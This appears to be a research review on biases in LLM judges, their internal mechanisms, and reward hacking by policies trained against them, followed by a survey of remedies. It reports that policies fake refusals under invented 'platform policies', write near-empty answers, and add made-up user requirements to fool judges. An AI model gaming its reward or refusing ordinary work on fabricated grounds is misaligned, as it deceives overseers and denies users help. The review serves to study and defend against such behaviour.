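Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, looked at activations instead of explanations. They took answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks and made a favorable and an unfavorable version of each for seven cues. Judges gave each answer a score from 1 to 10 without any written reasoning. These are the average changes for Llama 3.1 8B, which gave the unedited answers 5.84:

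| Cue | Favorable version | Change | Unfavorable version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' opinion | Most approved | −0.46 | Most disapproved | −1.56 |
| Author's identity | Positively viewed group | −0.19 | Extremist | −0.94 |
| Citations | Invented source added | +0.02 | Note that sources are missing | −0.79 |
| Length | A few extra phrases | +0.16 | Shortened | −0.60 |
| Revision | Carefully revised | +0.77 | Raw output, no human review | −0.57 |
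| Claimed model | GPT-4 | +0.01 | GPT-2 | −0.38 |
| Tone | Scholarly | +0.17 | Emotional | −0.07 |

Unfavorable notes had a far larger effect than favorable ones, and a note saying that most reviewers approved of an answer lowered its score. Lukassen and colleagues' results suggested a similar suspicion of endorsements.

To find a cue's direction, Xu and colleagues recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, in every layer, for the clean and the edited answer. They kept the pairs where the cue had moved the score by at least two points in the expected direction. For each pair, they subtracted the clean activation from the edited one, then summarized the differences as a single direction, for example the main axis along which they varied. They also trained classifiers to separate clean activations from strongly shifted ones and used the direction that separated them best. The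 directions from the two methods were moderately similar, with cosines of 0.55 to 0.65, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

These differences alone show only that the model registered the added words. To test whether the direction affects scores, they changed the activation *h* in one layer and let the model continue:

*h′* = *h* + α*v*,

where *v* is the cue's direction and α the strength of the push. This is called activation steering. For three unfavorable cues, adding the direction to a clean answer lowered its score much as the cue did, and subtracting it from an edited answer brought the score back close to the original. At least 93% of the outputs were still valid scores. A random direction of the same strength had a much smaller effect.

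This is good evidence that the direction can control the score, but weaker evidence that the cue normally works this way, because Xu and colleagues chose the strongest push that kept the outputs valid and the ranking of answers reasonably intact. They claim only that the direction is sufficient to change scores, and say that other routes may exist.

The cues seem to share part of their mechanism. Xu and colleagues found that steering with a cue's own direction moved scores 2 to 2.5 times as much as steering with another cue's direction at the same layer and strength, which in turn moved them 2.8 to 4.5 times as much as a random direction. If every cue acted through one general "give a lower score" direction, swapping directions would have made no difference, and if the mechanisms were entirely separate, another cue's direction would have done no better than a random one. Multiplying the ranges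 implies that a cue's own direction moved scores about 6 to 11 times as much as a random one, which is mostly below the tenfold minimum that the paper reports. Some of the overlap may be a general tendency towards low scores, because the researchers used only pairs with large score changes to find the directions.

Activations also partly predicted bad verdicts. A simple predictor based on the cue directions had an AUC of 0.82 on three held-out benchmarks, meaning that it would correctly rank a case where the score dropped against one where it did not 82% of the time. A language model given only the text had an AUC of 0.63.

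Two details of the design may have exaggerated the biases. The printed prompts have a slot for the answer but none for the question. If the judges saw no question, they had little to judge except the answer's presentation. The judges also saw only one version of an answer at a time. Xu and colleagues found that people rated annotated and original answers as equally good, but those people compared the two versions side by side, so they could see that the text was the same.

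### Searching explanations for unlisted cues

Even unreliable explanations can suggest what to test. Lai and colleagues' program BiasScope searches for new cues using a judge's explanations of its own mistakes. It first plants seven known cues in wrong answers from RewardBench. When the judge picks one of these answers, the program prompts it to explain the choice, and then to explain its mistaken reasoning further. A teacher model proposes new cues from these explanations and merges duplicates, and the program tests each remaining cue on JudgeBench.

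It found cues that were not on the starting list, including novelty, a preference for new or unusual information even when it is no better, and exact match, a preference for an answer that repeats the source's wording over an equally correct one worded differently.

This approach does not need faithful explanations, because the guessed cues are then tested on JudgeBench. A cue with no effect can still pass that test by chance. It is also unclear how much the explanations help. Asking for the further explanation raised the number of confirmed cues from 25 to 27 for Qwen2.5 7B and from 43 to 48 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The teacher saw the first explanation in both settings, so the comparison doesn't show how many cues it would have found without any explanations. It might have found most of them just by reading the mistakes.

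The count also depends on the teacher. For Llama 3.1 8B, the program confirmed 29 cues with Qwen2.5 72B as teacher, 19 with gpt-oss-120b and 9 with gpt-oss-20b. In a single round, the count for Mistral 7B rose with more data, from 12 with a quarter of a large dataset to 27 with all of it. A judge's total therefore doesn't measure how many biases it has, although totals from the same teacher and data can be roughly compared.

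### Closed frontier judges

Xu and colleagues read activations only in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B, three mid-sized open models. They tested scores in four other judges as well. Steering requires access to a model's weights, which rules out GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 but not Llama 3.3 70B or DeepSeek-V3. On average, unfavorable cues lowered scores by this much:

| Judge | Change in score |
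|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | −0.94 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.85 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.61 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.55 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.36 |

The three smallest open models have the largest drops and the stronger models have smaller ones, although the paper's main text says that the effect does not track model size. GPT-4.1's scores still fell under unfavorable cues and barely rose under favorable ones, as the small judges' scores did. This does not establish that GPT-4.1 has the same kind of internal direction, since different internal processes can produce the same pattern of scores.

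GPT-4.1 also dates from 2025 and does not reason at length. All the steered judges gave their score immediately, whereas a reasoning-trained judge may write thousands of tokens between reading a cue and reaching a verdict. The cue's effect could fade or build up as the judge reasons. Steering a large open reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1 would test this without access to a closed model.

Explanations from closed reasoning models are also harder to study, because providers often show users only a summary of the reasoning. If a cue is missing from the summary, outsiders cannot tell whether it was also missing from the full reasoning.

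## Models trained against a judge

Training a model against a judge is a harder test of the judge than any fixed benchmark, because the model can change its answers to suit the judge, while benchmark items such as the flawed proofs in *Hard2Verify* stay the same. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) writes several answers to each prompt, and the judge's scores serve as rewards. Over hundreds or thousands of steps, highly rewarded answers become more likely.

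Many training methods add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the formula for the best possible policy under such a penalty:

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(R(y)/β)

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model writes answer *y*, R(y) is the reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose one in 1,000 of the starting model's answers contains a trick that adds 1 to the reward, and all answers are otherwise equal. On a benchmark of ordinary answers, the trick would affect 0.1% of items. If training reached the optimum, the policy would use the trick in 13% of its answers with β at 0.2, and in 96% with β at 0.1. Real training stops short of the optimum, but the example shows how a trick too rare to noticeably lower a judge's benchmark score can end up in most of a policy's answers.

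In an early case, Singhal and colleagues found that reward gains in training on human preferences came largely from longer answers, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on generated code.

### Planting a bias and training against it

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tracked how a known bias grew as they trained a small model, Qwen3-4B. The reward was a judge's ordinary score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer showed a chosen feature: certain words, a certain format, a blessing, or self-praise. They call it reward hacking when the part of the reward that comes from the bias rises while true quality stalls or falls.

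This happened in six of their eight combinations of feature and task. On one set of instruction-following tasks, hacking began at step 116 for the favored words, step 301 for the format and step 478 for self-praise. The order matched how often each feature appeared in good answers early in training. The odds that an answer was good were 1.09 times as high with the favored words as without them, but 0.53 times as high with self-praise. A cue that tends to appear in good answers therefore spreads sooner, because training rewards it along with the quality. In the two combinations without hacking, Wang and colleagues suspect that the model wrote the favored feature too rarely for training to reinforce it.

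Training with the self-praise bonus lowered the model's score on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, from 42.8 to 36.1, while training on the ordinary score raised it to 47.4. The bonus of 0.5 was large, given that an ordinary score above 0.5 counts as success. The experiment shows that a rare feature can spread, but it is weaker evidence about judges with only a slight preference.

### Judges that imitate gpt-oss-120b

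In March 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared judges with and without reasoning as sources of reward. People cannot grade every answer a policy writes, so gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, stood in for the true standard. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9. The researchers then trained Qwen3 models to reproduce those scores:

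- The judges without reasoning had 1.7, 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters and learned to output the score directly.
- The reasoning judges had 1.7, 4 or 8 billion parameters. They learned from gpt-oss-120b's chains of thought as well as its scores, and then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the right one.

Each judge then supplied the reward for training three small chat models for up to 1,200 steps. At intervals, both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b scored each model's answers to 1,000 new prompts.

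The training judge's score rose to a high level in every case, usually to nearly 9. The table shows how gpt-oss-120b's score changed over the same period. Liu and colleagues present these results as curves, so the last column gives only the direction of change. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha times 100. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance, but it also gives credit for near misses.

| Training judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b before policy training | gpt-oss-120b's score of the policy |
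|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Peaks, then falls |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Peaks, then falls |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Keeps rising |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on scores alone | 85.1 | Peaks, then falls |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on scores alone | 86.0 | Peaks, then falls |

Among judges without reasoning, larger ones let policies reach a higher peak in performance and delayed the decline that followed, but every policy was severely hacking its judge by the end. Liu and colleagues tried penalizing drift from the starting model with the 14B judge, but none of the four penalty strengths prevented the hacking. The smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, also failed, though the performance of policies trained against it fell less than that of policies trained against its non-reasoning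 counterpart.

A judge's agreement on fixed answers did not predict these outcomes. The policy trained against the judge with the highest agreement in the table learned to hack it, and the two 4B reasoning judges differed by less than a point in agreement but had opposite outcomes.

Longer reasoning also helped. Liu and colleagues trained 8B judges to reason for about 43, 200 or 980 tokens on average. Policies trained with the 43-token judge hacked it more severely than policies trained with the 200-token judge hacked theirs. When gpt-oss-120b scored the policies, those trained with the 980-token judge scored highest of the three groups.

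### What the policies learned to write

The policies' answers undercut these apparently good results for reasoning judges. The scores that gpt-oss-120b gave the policies trained with the 4B reasoning judge rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster. By step 1,100, the policy based on Llama 3.1 8B had stopped helping users. When asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, it refused, claiming that "platform policy" forbade writing essays. It then marked the end of its response, added a note that the response had correctly refused, and invented a policy that banned exactly this request. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 of its answers and found the same strategy throughout.

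gpt-oss-120b gave the refusal a 9. Its reasoning treated the invented policy as real and concluded that the answer contained nothing adversarial, although the prompt told it to look for such content and to mark it down. Rewriting the prompt to target this specific pattern did not help.

The strategy also worked on a different judge. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard's second version, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the policy scored 89.6%, just above DeepSeek-R1 and behind only o3 among the released models. It scored 39.1% on the harder general prompts. The policies based on the other two chat models did worse on this benchmark, so the strategy depends partly on the starting model.

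A policy trained with an 8B reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers scored higher still, at 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the general prompts. Without the benchmark's correction for style, the scores were 99.2% and 97.2%. The policy added requirements to the user's request that its own answer already met. GPT-4.1 tended to accept these as the user's own wishes and preferred the answer that satisfied them.

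The reasoning judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's own chains of thought, so they had probably copied some of its blind spots too. A text that misled one of these judges could then also mislead gpt-oss-120b, and both scores would rise together. The judges trained on scores alone did not learn to reason as gpt-oss-120b does, and the policies exploited flaws in them that gpt-oss-120b did not share. Liu and colleagues conclude, more hopefully, that supervising a judge's reasoning process may be critical to its effectiveness. The slow early rise may reflect better answers. Human ratings of the answers from around step 600 would show whether it does.

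### Near-empty answers

Giving the judge the correct answer does not remove the problem. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy trained against a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge that was given reference answers. The policy collapsed into writing near-empty answers, which the judge passed about 90% of the time. Many other judges, including some leading closed models, also passed such answers on some questions.

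Larger judges were not safer. Averaged over five sets of questions, the 7B Qwen2.5 judge accepted 12.6% of near-empty answers and the 72B judge accepted 66.8%. Across the Qwen2.5 family, the rate was lowest for the 0.5B model, which could barely judge at all, rose for the 1.5B and 3B models, fell for the 7B and 14B models, and rose again for the two largest. Size made little difference for Llama 3, where the rate was 76.9% for the 8B model and 80.6% for the 70B model.

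Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and compare the reference with their own solution, overlooking the answer they are supposed to grade. In support of this, removing the question from the prompt cut the 72B judge's false-acceptance rate on school maths problems from 87.6% to zero. On open-ended questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Having the judge reason first and taking a majority vote over five attempts lowered the 72B judge's overall rate to 50.9% but raised the 7B judge's to 40.4%.

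Retraining worked much better. Zhao and colleagues trained a 7B judge on 160,000 ordinary grading examples plus 20,000 answers that they had cut off after the first sentence and labelled wrong. The judge accepted 0.1% of near-empty answers, and its kappa with human graders was 0.90, up from 0.80 for the untrained model. Most of the improvement came from the ordinary examples, since a 7B judge trained on those alone accepted only 1.1%. The added examples mainly helped in the worst case, where the rate fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. These tests used fixed answers, so they do not show whether a policy in training would find some other weakness in the retrained judge.

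### Which flaw a policy finds

A policy can exploit a judge's flaw only if it sometimes writes the kind of answer the judge overrates. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this into a prediction by multiplying how often the starting policy writes each type of empty or deceptive answer by how often the judge accepts it. With 256 answers per training step, a type the policy writes 4% of the time and the judge accepts 63% of the time earns 256 × 0.04 × 0.63, or about 6.5 undeserved rewards per step.

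In the 12 main runs where a policy exploited its judge, it first exploited the type with the highest product. The type the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only 6 of them. No type that started below 1.9 rewards per step took over in these runs. Accuracy on ordinary answers was also a poor guide to which judge would be exploited. One judge graded 97.9% of ordinary answers correctly and another 93.3%, yet policies exploited the first in all three runs on hard problems and the second in one.

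Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The algorithm measures each reward against the rewards for other answers to the same prompt, so an undeserved reward stands out more when the policy rarely solves the problem. Such a reward counted about 2.6 times as much on hard problems as on easy ones.

This weakness is mostly fixed in newer judges. Qwen3.8 27B, released in 2026, accepted none of 14 types of answer more than 1.5% of the time. Qwen3.6 35B accepted one type 84.7% of the time and almost none of the others. A policy could still exploit that one type, since writing it 4% of the time would earn nearly nine undeserved rewards per step.

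Lyu and colleagues had to plant these types of answer in the policy's earlier training because the policy hardly ever wrote them by itself (19 times in 174,760 answers). Without the planted answers, no exploitation occurred within 300 steps. The study used only one policy, a small one with 1.5 billion parameters.

Fixing one flaw in the reward can lead the policy to exploit another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3B Llama model against Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, the reward model that resisted planted cues well in JudgeBiasBench. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward made answers shorter, as intended, but also more confident in tone, and the model's accuracy on open trivia questions dropped. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed. They conclude that the pressure moved from length to confidence, though some of the change may have happened simply because hedges take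 up words and a model that has to be brief will drop them. They also prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a repair that works from one that moves the bias elsewhere, so a test has to use the answers that the policy writes after training.

### What a simulated standard can stand for

Using a strong model in place of human graders gives researchers a consistent target and a second score throughout training, which helps them see when a weaker judge's scores diverge from the target's. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which uses the same design, points out that a fixed bias in either judge shifts that judge's whole curve up or down by a constant, so it cannot make one curve fall while the other rises.

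The bias in gpt-oss-120b's scores grew during training. Its tendency to accept invented policies had little effect while the models answered normally, but the effect increased as they learned to invent policies. So if the two judges' scores diverge, the model being trained is probably hacking its judge, but if they rise together, it may have improved or may be fooling both judges.

A panel of judges is harder to fool than a single judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts a requirement as met only if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all agree that it is. Each model matches human graders in medicine and science about as well as human graders match each other. The paper treats the panel as a stronger reference rather than as the truth, and a weakness that all three models share would go unnoticed.

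Liu and colleagues' standard and GPT-4.1 both date from 2025, so their study cannot show whether a frontier reasoning judge from 2026 would accept a made-up policy. People also did not rate the policies' answers over the course of training, so it is unknown when the answers began to get worse for users.

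## Remedies as a test of where the bias comes from

A remedy for a bias also tests where the bias comes from. If a new prompt stops a judge from following a surface cue, the judge could already tell which answer was better and lacked only the right criterion. If prompts fail and retraining works, the preference was probably in the model's weights. But most of these tests, like CALM's length test, plant the cue only in the worse answer, so a remedy that teaches the judge to penalize the cue also appears to remove the bias.

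### A written plan before the verdict

Huang and colleagues designed PlanJudge in January 2026 to counter the weaknesses they had found in reasoning-trained judges. The judge works from an evaluation plan that separates primary criteria from secondary ones. They tried three kinds of plan:

- Heuristic plans, which the researchers wrote by hand for each type of problem.
- Self-written plans, which the judge writes after reading the user's question but before seeing the answers.
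- Combined plans, which draw on both.

These are the scores on EvalBiasBench, in percent:

| Judge | No plan | Heuristic | Self-written | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.25 | 92.11 | 81.25 | 98.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.00 | 75.00 | 81.25 | 97.50 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.50 | 87.50 | 75.00 | 93.59 |
| QwQ-32B | 67.50 | 82.50 | 83.75 | 95.00 |

R1's rise from 65.00% to 97.50% is a rise from 52 to 78 items out of 80, far more than chance could produce. (Two scores in the table fit fewer than 80 items: 92.11% is 70 of 76 and 93.59% is 73 of 78. Huang and colleagues probably left out items on which the judge gave no usable verdict.)

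The combined plans may owe much of their success to hints. Huang and colleagues print their heuristic plans only for RewardBench, and these describe how the better answers in each section differ from the worse ones. The plan for ordinary chat describes the inferior answer as typically brief and tells the judge to value completeness over "mere brevity". If the EvalBiasBench plans follow the same pattern, they describe the trap in each section. The printed prompts for self-written and combined plans are identical, so the heuristic text probably fills the "evaluation domain" slot in the combined version. The prompt for carrying out any plan also tells the judge not to let length influence it, which warns against one of EvalBiasBench's six kinds of misleading answer.

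The self-written plans are therefore the fairest test. They brought R1 up to 65 items, matching V3's score without a plan, and QwQ up to 67, one more than Qwen2.5. V3 did not improve with a self-written plan, and Qwen2.5 lost six items. This suggests that R1 and QwQ could still spot these faults after reasoning training but gave the wrong criteria too much weight, which a plan corrected.

With the combined plans, V3 and R1 also each improved from 7 to 11 correct out of 12 on the items where the worse answer repeats familiar knowledge. Zhou and colleagues count such failures as judging errors. A plan adds no knowledge, so unless the plan revealed the answer, the judges already had the knowledge they needed.

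On LLMBar, the combined plans raised all four judges by 3.8 to 10.3 points. The two reasoning judges gained almost entirely on the 134 pairs whose worse answer replies to a similar instruction from another source, where R1 went from 94 right to 119. (The paper's breakdown seems to swap this column with the one for the 46 hand-written pairs, since 88.81% is 119 of 134 but matches no whole number out of 46.)

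Combined plans raised overall accuracy, measured by the RewardBench total, by 0.4 to 3.4 points, mostly through safety items, where R1 rose from 87.7% to 97.9%. R1's score on reasoning items fell from 94.8% to 87.7%, which would be a serious loss. But the true fall may be smaller, because the section scores with a plan have an item-weighted average of about 90.1%, while the paper reports a total of 92.5%.

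A judge can also be trained to plan. In *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) had a judge generate plans, carry them out and learn from the results in a self-training loop. Huang and colleagues present their prompt as a cheaper alternative, but they did not compare the two.

### Warnings, examples and self-reflection

Qian Wang and colleagues tested three prompts in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*. A targeted prompt told the judge to form its own judgment before considering popular opinion, check expert claims, treat all positions equally and ignore irrelevant details. A second prompt gave five worked examples per bias of a judge resisting a cue. A general self-reflection prompt told the judge to check whether it was biased, without naming any bias.

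They tried each prompt on one preference set (Truthy) and one exam subject (chemistry). The table shows average accuracy over the five judges, in percent, with the cue always supporting a wrong answer:

| Cue and questions | No cue | Cue | Cue + targeted prompt | Cue + self-reflection | Cue + examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, Truthy | 64 | 47 | 66 | 57 | 74 |
| Majority, chemistry | 50 | 50 | 48 | 58 | 54 |
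| Authority, Truthy | 65 | 64 | 66 | 65 | 78 |
| Authority, chemistry | 55 | 39 | 53 | 55 | 51 |

The cue substantially lowered accuracy in only two of these rows, and in both the targeted prompt restored it to about its level without a cue. This is consistent with judges that could compare the answers but had no instruction about endorsements.

The worked examples look even better on Truthy, but they raised accuracy well above the level without a cue, so they did more than remove a bias. In the printed examples for majority and authority, the endorsed answer is always wrong, so a judge could learn to reject whatever the crowd or the professor supports. With only two answers, that rule is right every time in this test. With ten options, as in chemistry, it helps much less, and the examples did help less there. Wang and colleagues did not test the prompts with endorsements on right answers,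 so they cannot rule out that the judges learned this rule.

The remedies sometimes lowered accuracy. Under the majority cue in chemistry, the targeted prompt lowered Llama 3.3 from 43% to 31%, and the examples lowered GPT-4o from 43% to 30%. The examples apparently raised Llama 3.3 from 43% to 81% on the same questions, but it had scored only 35% with no cue. Removing a bias cannot explain a score so far above the no-cue result, and the 81% figure may be a mistake. Given the noise in this study's scores, changes of a few points mean little.

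The distraction test gives clearer evidence that examples can remove a bias. On Truthy, Llama scored 45% when the irrelevant sentence was about the right answer and 73% when it was about the wrong one. With worked examples, it scored 59% and 58%, so the gap shrank from 28 points to 1 while the average barely changed. Answer-order bias was harder to fix. The three prompts changed average accuracy by between −5 and +4 points, with no consistent gain.

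Wang and colleagues conclude that self-reflection works better for reasoning models, but their figures for the majority and authority cues do not support this. Over the four rows in the table, self-reflection raised accuracy by an average of 8.8 points for the two reasoning judges and 8.0 for the other three.

In October 2026, Yin and colleagues repeated this kind of test on stronger judges and seven cues. Their "bias-aware" prompt warns the judge about the cue in advance. In "self-debiasing", the judge gives a verdict, critiques in writing whether a named bias influenced that verdict, and decides again. Self-debiasing improved 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and cue. The warning improved 13, left 1 unchanged and slightly worsened 7.

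The warning worked best against invented citations:

| Judge | No remedy | Warning | Self-debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

Gemma, the weakest judge, gained about twice as many points from the warning as either of the other two, but it also started with more errors. The warning removed 49% of Gemma's errors, compared with 56% of Claude's and 40% of gpt-oss's.

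Of Claude's 106 original errors, the warning corrected 62, while self-debiasing, in which Claude reviewed its verdict afterwards, corrected only 28. Self-debiasing did worse because Claude used the wrong standard, even though it had the knowledge to reject the answer. In its critiques, it typically recognized that the citation was fake and the claim false, but still called its verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

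Yin and colleagues also tested self-critique with a prompt that did not say which bias to look for. They say this general critique is nearly as effective as one that names the bias, and their results support that for answer order and emotional tone. For length, the general critique raised Claude's accuracy only from 94.0% to 94.8%, compared with 98.6% when the prompt named length. For authority, accuracy reached 80.8% with the general critique and 84.4% with the specific one. A prompt that described all seven biases without saying which applied did as well as the specific prompt on authority and nearly as well on length. So the judge seems to need a description of the relevant bias in its prompt, but it can pick that description out of a list.

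### A second model as critic

The Reasoning-based Bias Detector, which Yang, Bao and colleagues introduced in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (2025), leaves the judge unchanged. A separate model reads the question, the answers and the judge's verdict, and checks whether the verdict is biased. If it is, the detector sends its reasoning to the judge, which gives a new verdict. The process repeats until the detector finds no bias or the process reaches a limit.

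To train their bias detectors, Yang and colleagues planted four cues: length, answer order, majority opinion and emotional tone. They labelled a verdict biased if the judge was right without the cue and wrong with it. A teacher model then wrote an analysis of each verdict, and they kept the analyses that reached the correct label, about 1,670 in all. They used these to train detectors with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

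They also checked for a shortcut that Wang and colleagues' examples make possible, which is to prefer the shorter answer. They trained another detector on the labels alone, without the written analyses, and tested both on length pairs where the longer answer was always right. The label-only detector got none of them right because it had learned to prefer short answers. The detector trained on analyses stayed accurate, which is good evidence that it had learned something more general.

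The 8-billion-parameter detector raised the accuracy of eight judges by 18.5 points on average, and the weaker judges gained the most. On length, Llama 3.1 8B went from 20.2% to 92.0%, Llama 3.1 70B from 56.2% to 94.0% and GPT-4o from 71.6% to 91.2%.

Much of the gain for weak judges probably comes from the detector's own ability. Yang and colleagues also report that Llama 3.1 8B with the detector was right both with and without the cue on 44.0% of the pairs. It was therefore right on the cued version but wrong on the plain version of 48% of the pairs, which removing a bias cannot explain. The questions are school maths problems, and the detector, built from a model with R1-style reasoning, compares the answers in its analysis and can presumably tell which one is right. GPT-4o was right on only the cued version of about 5% of the pairs, so its gain is better evidence that the detector removed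 a bias.

Yang and colleagues report that the detector generalizes well to other biases. Yin and colleagues tested it with newer judges on three cues it hadn't trained on. It raised all three judges' accuracy on authority, by 2.4 to 10.8 points. On confident wording and formatting, it lowered accuracy in five of six cases, by 1.0 to 2.6 points, or at most 13 verdicts in 500. The larger problem was with answer order, which the detector had trained on, because it made judges that were already fairly consistent less so. The share of verdicts that stayed the same when the answers swapped places fell from 83.7% to 60.4% for Gemma, from 87.4% to 82.0% for Claude and from 80.0% to 76.2% for gpt-oss.

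### Retraining the judge

Reward models take no instructions, so a warning cannot help them. Zhou and colleagues proposed "bias-aware training" for reward models and generative judges. They generated worse answers that carry a cue, such as a citation or a confident tone, and trained judges to prefer the better answer. They trained generative judges with reinforcement learning and reward models with contrastive learning, which widens the gap between the scores of the better and worse answers.

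Zhou and colleagues report that the method reduces bias while "largely preserving general evaluation capability", which suggests some loss. The training covers the same list of cues as JudgeBiasBench, so gains on that benchmark do not show how the judge would handle a new cue. The method also shares a risk with the label-only detector: if citations always come with the worse answer in training, a judge can learn to penalize them instead of ignoring them. Most of JudgeBiasBench also puts its cues in the worse answer.

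Even when retraining removes a bias, a better prompt might have removed it too. To tell whether the bias comes from a learned preference or a missing criterion, researchers would have to try both a good prompt and retraining on the same generative judge. Retraining can also create a preference. Zhou and colleagues found that models fine-tuned for judging were generally more easily swayed than general-purpose models. They attribute this to training that rewards superficial correlations.

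### Swaps, rubrics and step-by-step prompts

*Judging the Judges* compared nine strategies, including a plain prompt, on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. The other strategies include using a rubric with five criteria, reasoning step by step, and judging each pair in both orders and calling a tie if the verdicts disagree. The combined strategy uses all three.

This table gives agreement with the labels, in percent, on 400 MT-Bench comparisons and about 200 adversarial LLMBar pairs:

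| Judge | MT-Bench: plain | Step by step | Combined | LLMBar: plain | Step by step | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 83.5 | 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 65.2 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 87.0 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 76.4 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 | 66.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 70.5 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 81.0 |

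The combined strategy was best on MT-Bench for three judges but lowered Llama's LLMBar score by 13 points. The tie rule explains most of this difference. A declared tie can match the human label on MT-Bench but always counts as a mistake on LLMBar, which has no ties. On LLMBar, swapping alone lowered every judge's score, by 1.5 to 11.1 points. The MT-Bench gains may therefore partly reflect better handling of ties rather than less bias.

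Step-by-step reasoning was safer and never lowered a judge's score in the table. It helped Claude Sonnet 4 the most and had no effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons at length by default.

None of these strategies did much to reduce the formatting bias. The study showed judges the same content in markdown (with headings, lists and bold type) and in plain prose. On a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means always choosing markdown, step-by-step reasoning lowered Claude's score from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. The combined strategy raised Claude's to 0.73. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. No strategy reduced the preference for longer answers across all the judges either.

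These strategies were designed to improve judging in general, and the results show that they do little against this specific bias. An instruction to ignore formatting might still reduce the preference for markdown, but the study did not test one. It recommends either adding such an instruction or converting all answers to one format before judging. Converting the answers would work whatever the cause of the bias, because the judge would see no difference in formatting.

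### Panels and debate

A panel cannot average out a bias that all its members share. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that the results of multi-model voting depended heavily on which models voted. Running one judge five times and taking the majority verdict worked better than averaging its scores or keeping the best one, since a single biased score can raise an average.

Letting judges discuss the answers can make them more biased. In *Judging with Many Minds* (2025), several model agents debated before giving a verdict, and consistency under planted cues fell after the first round for every type of bias. The 95% interval for the fall was 7 to 12 percentage points for answer order and 3 to 6 for majority opinion. Consistency did not recover in later rounds, except by at most about one point for majority opinion in the third round. An agent that reads another's biased argument may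 treat it as evidence, much as some judges treat a claim that 90% of people prefer an answer.
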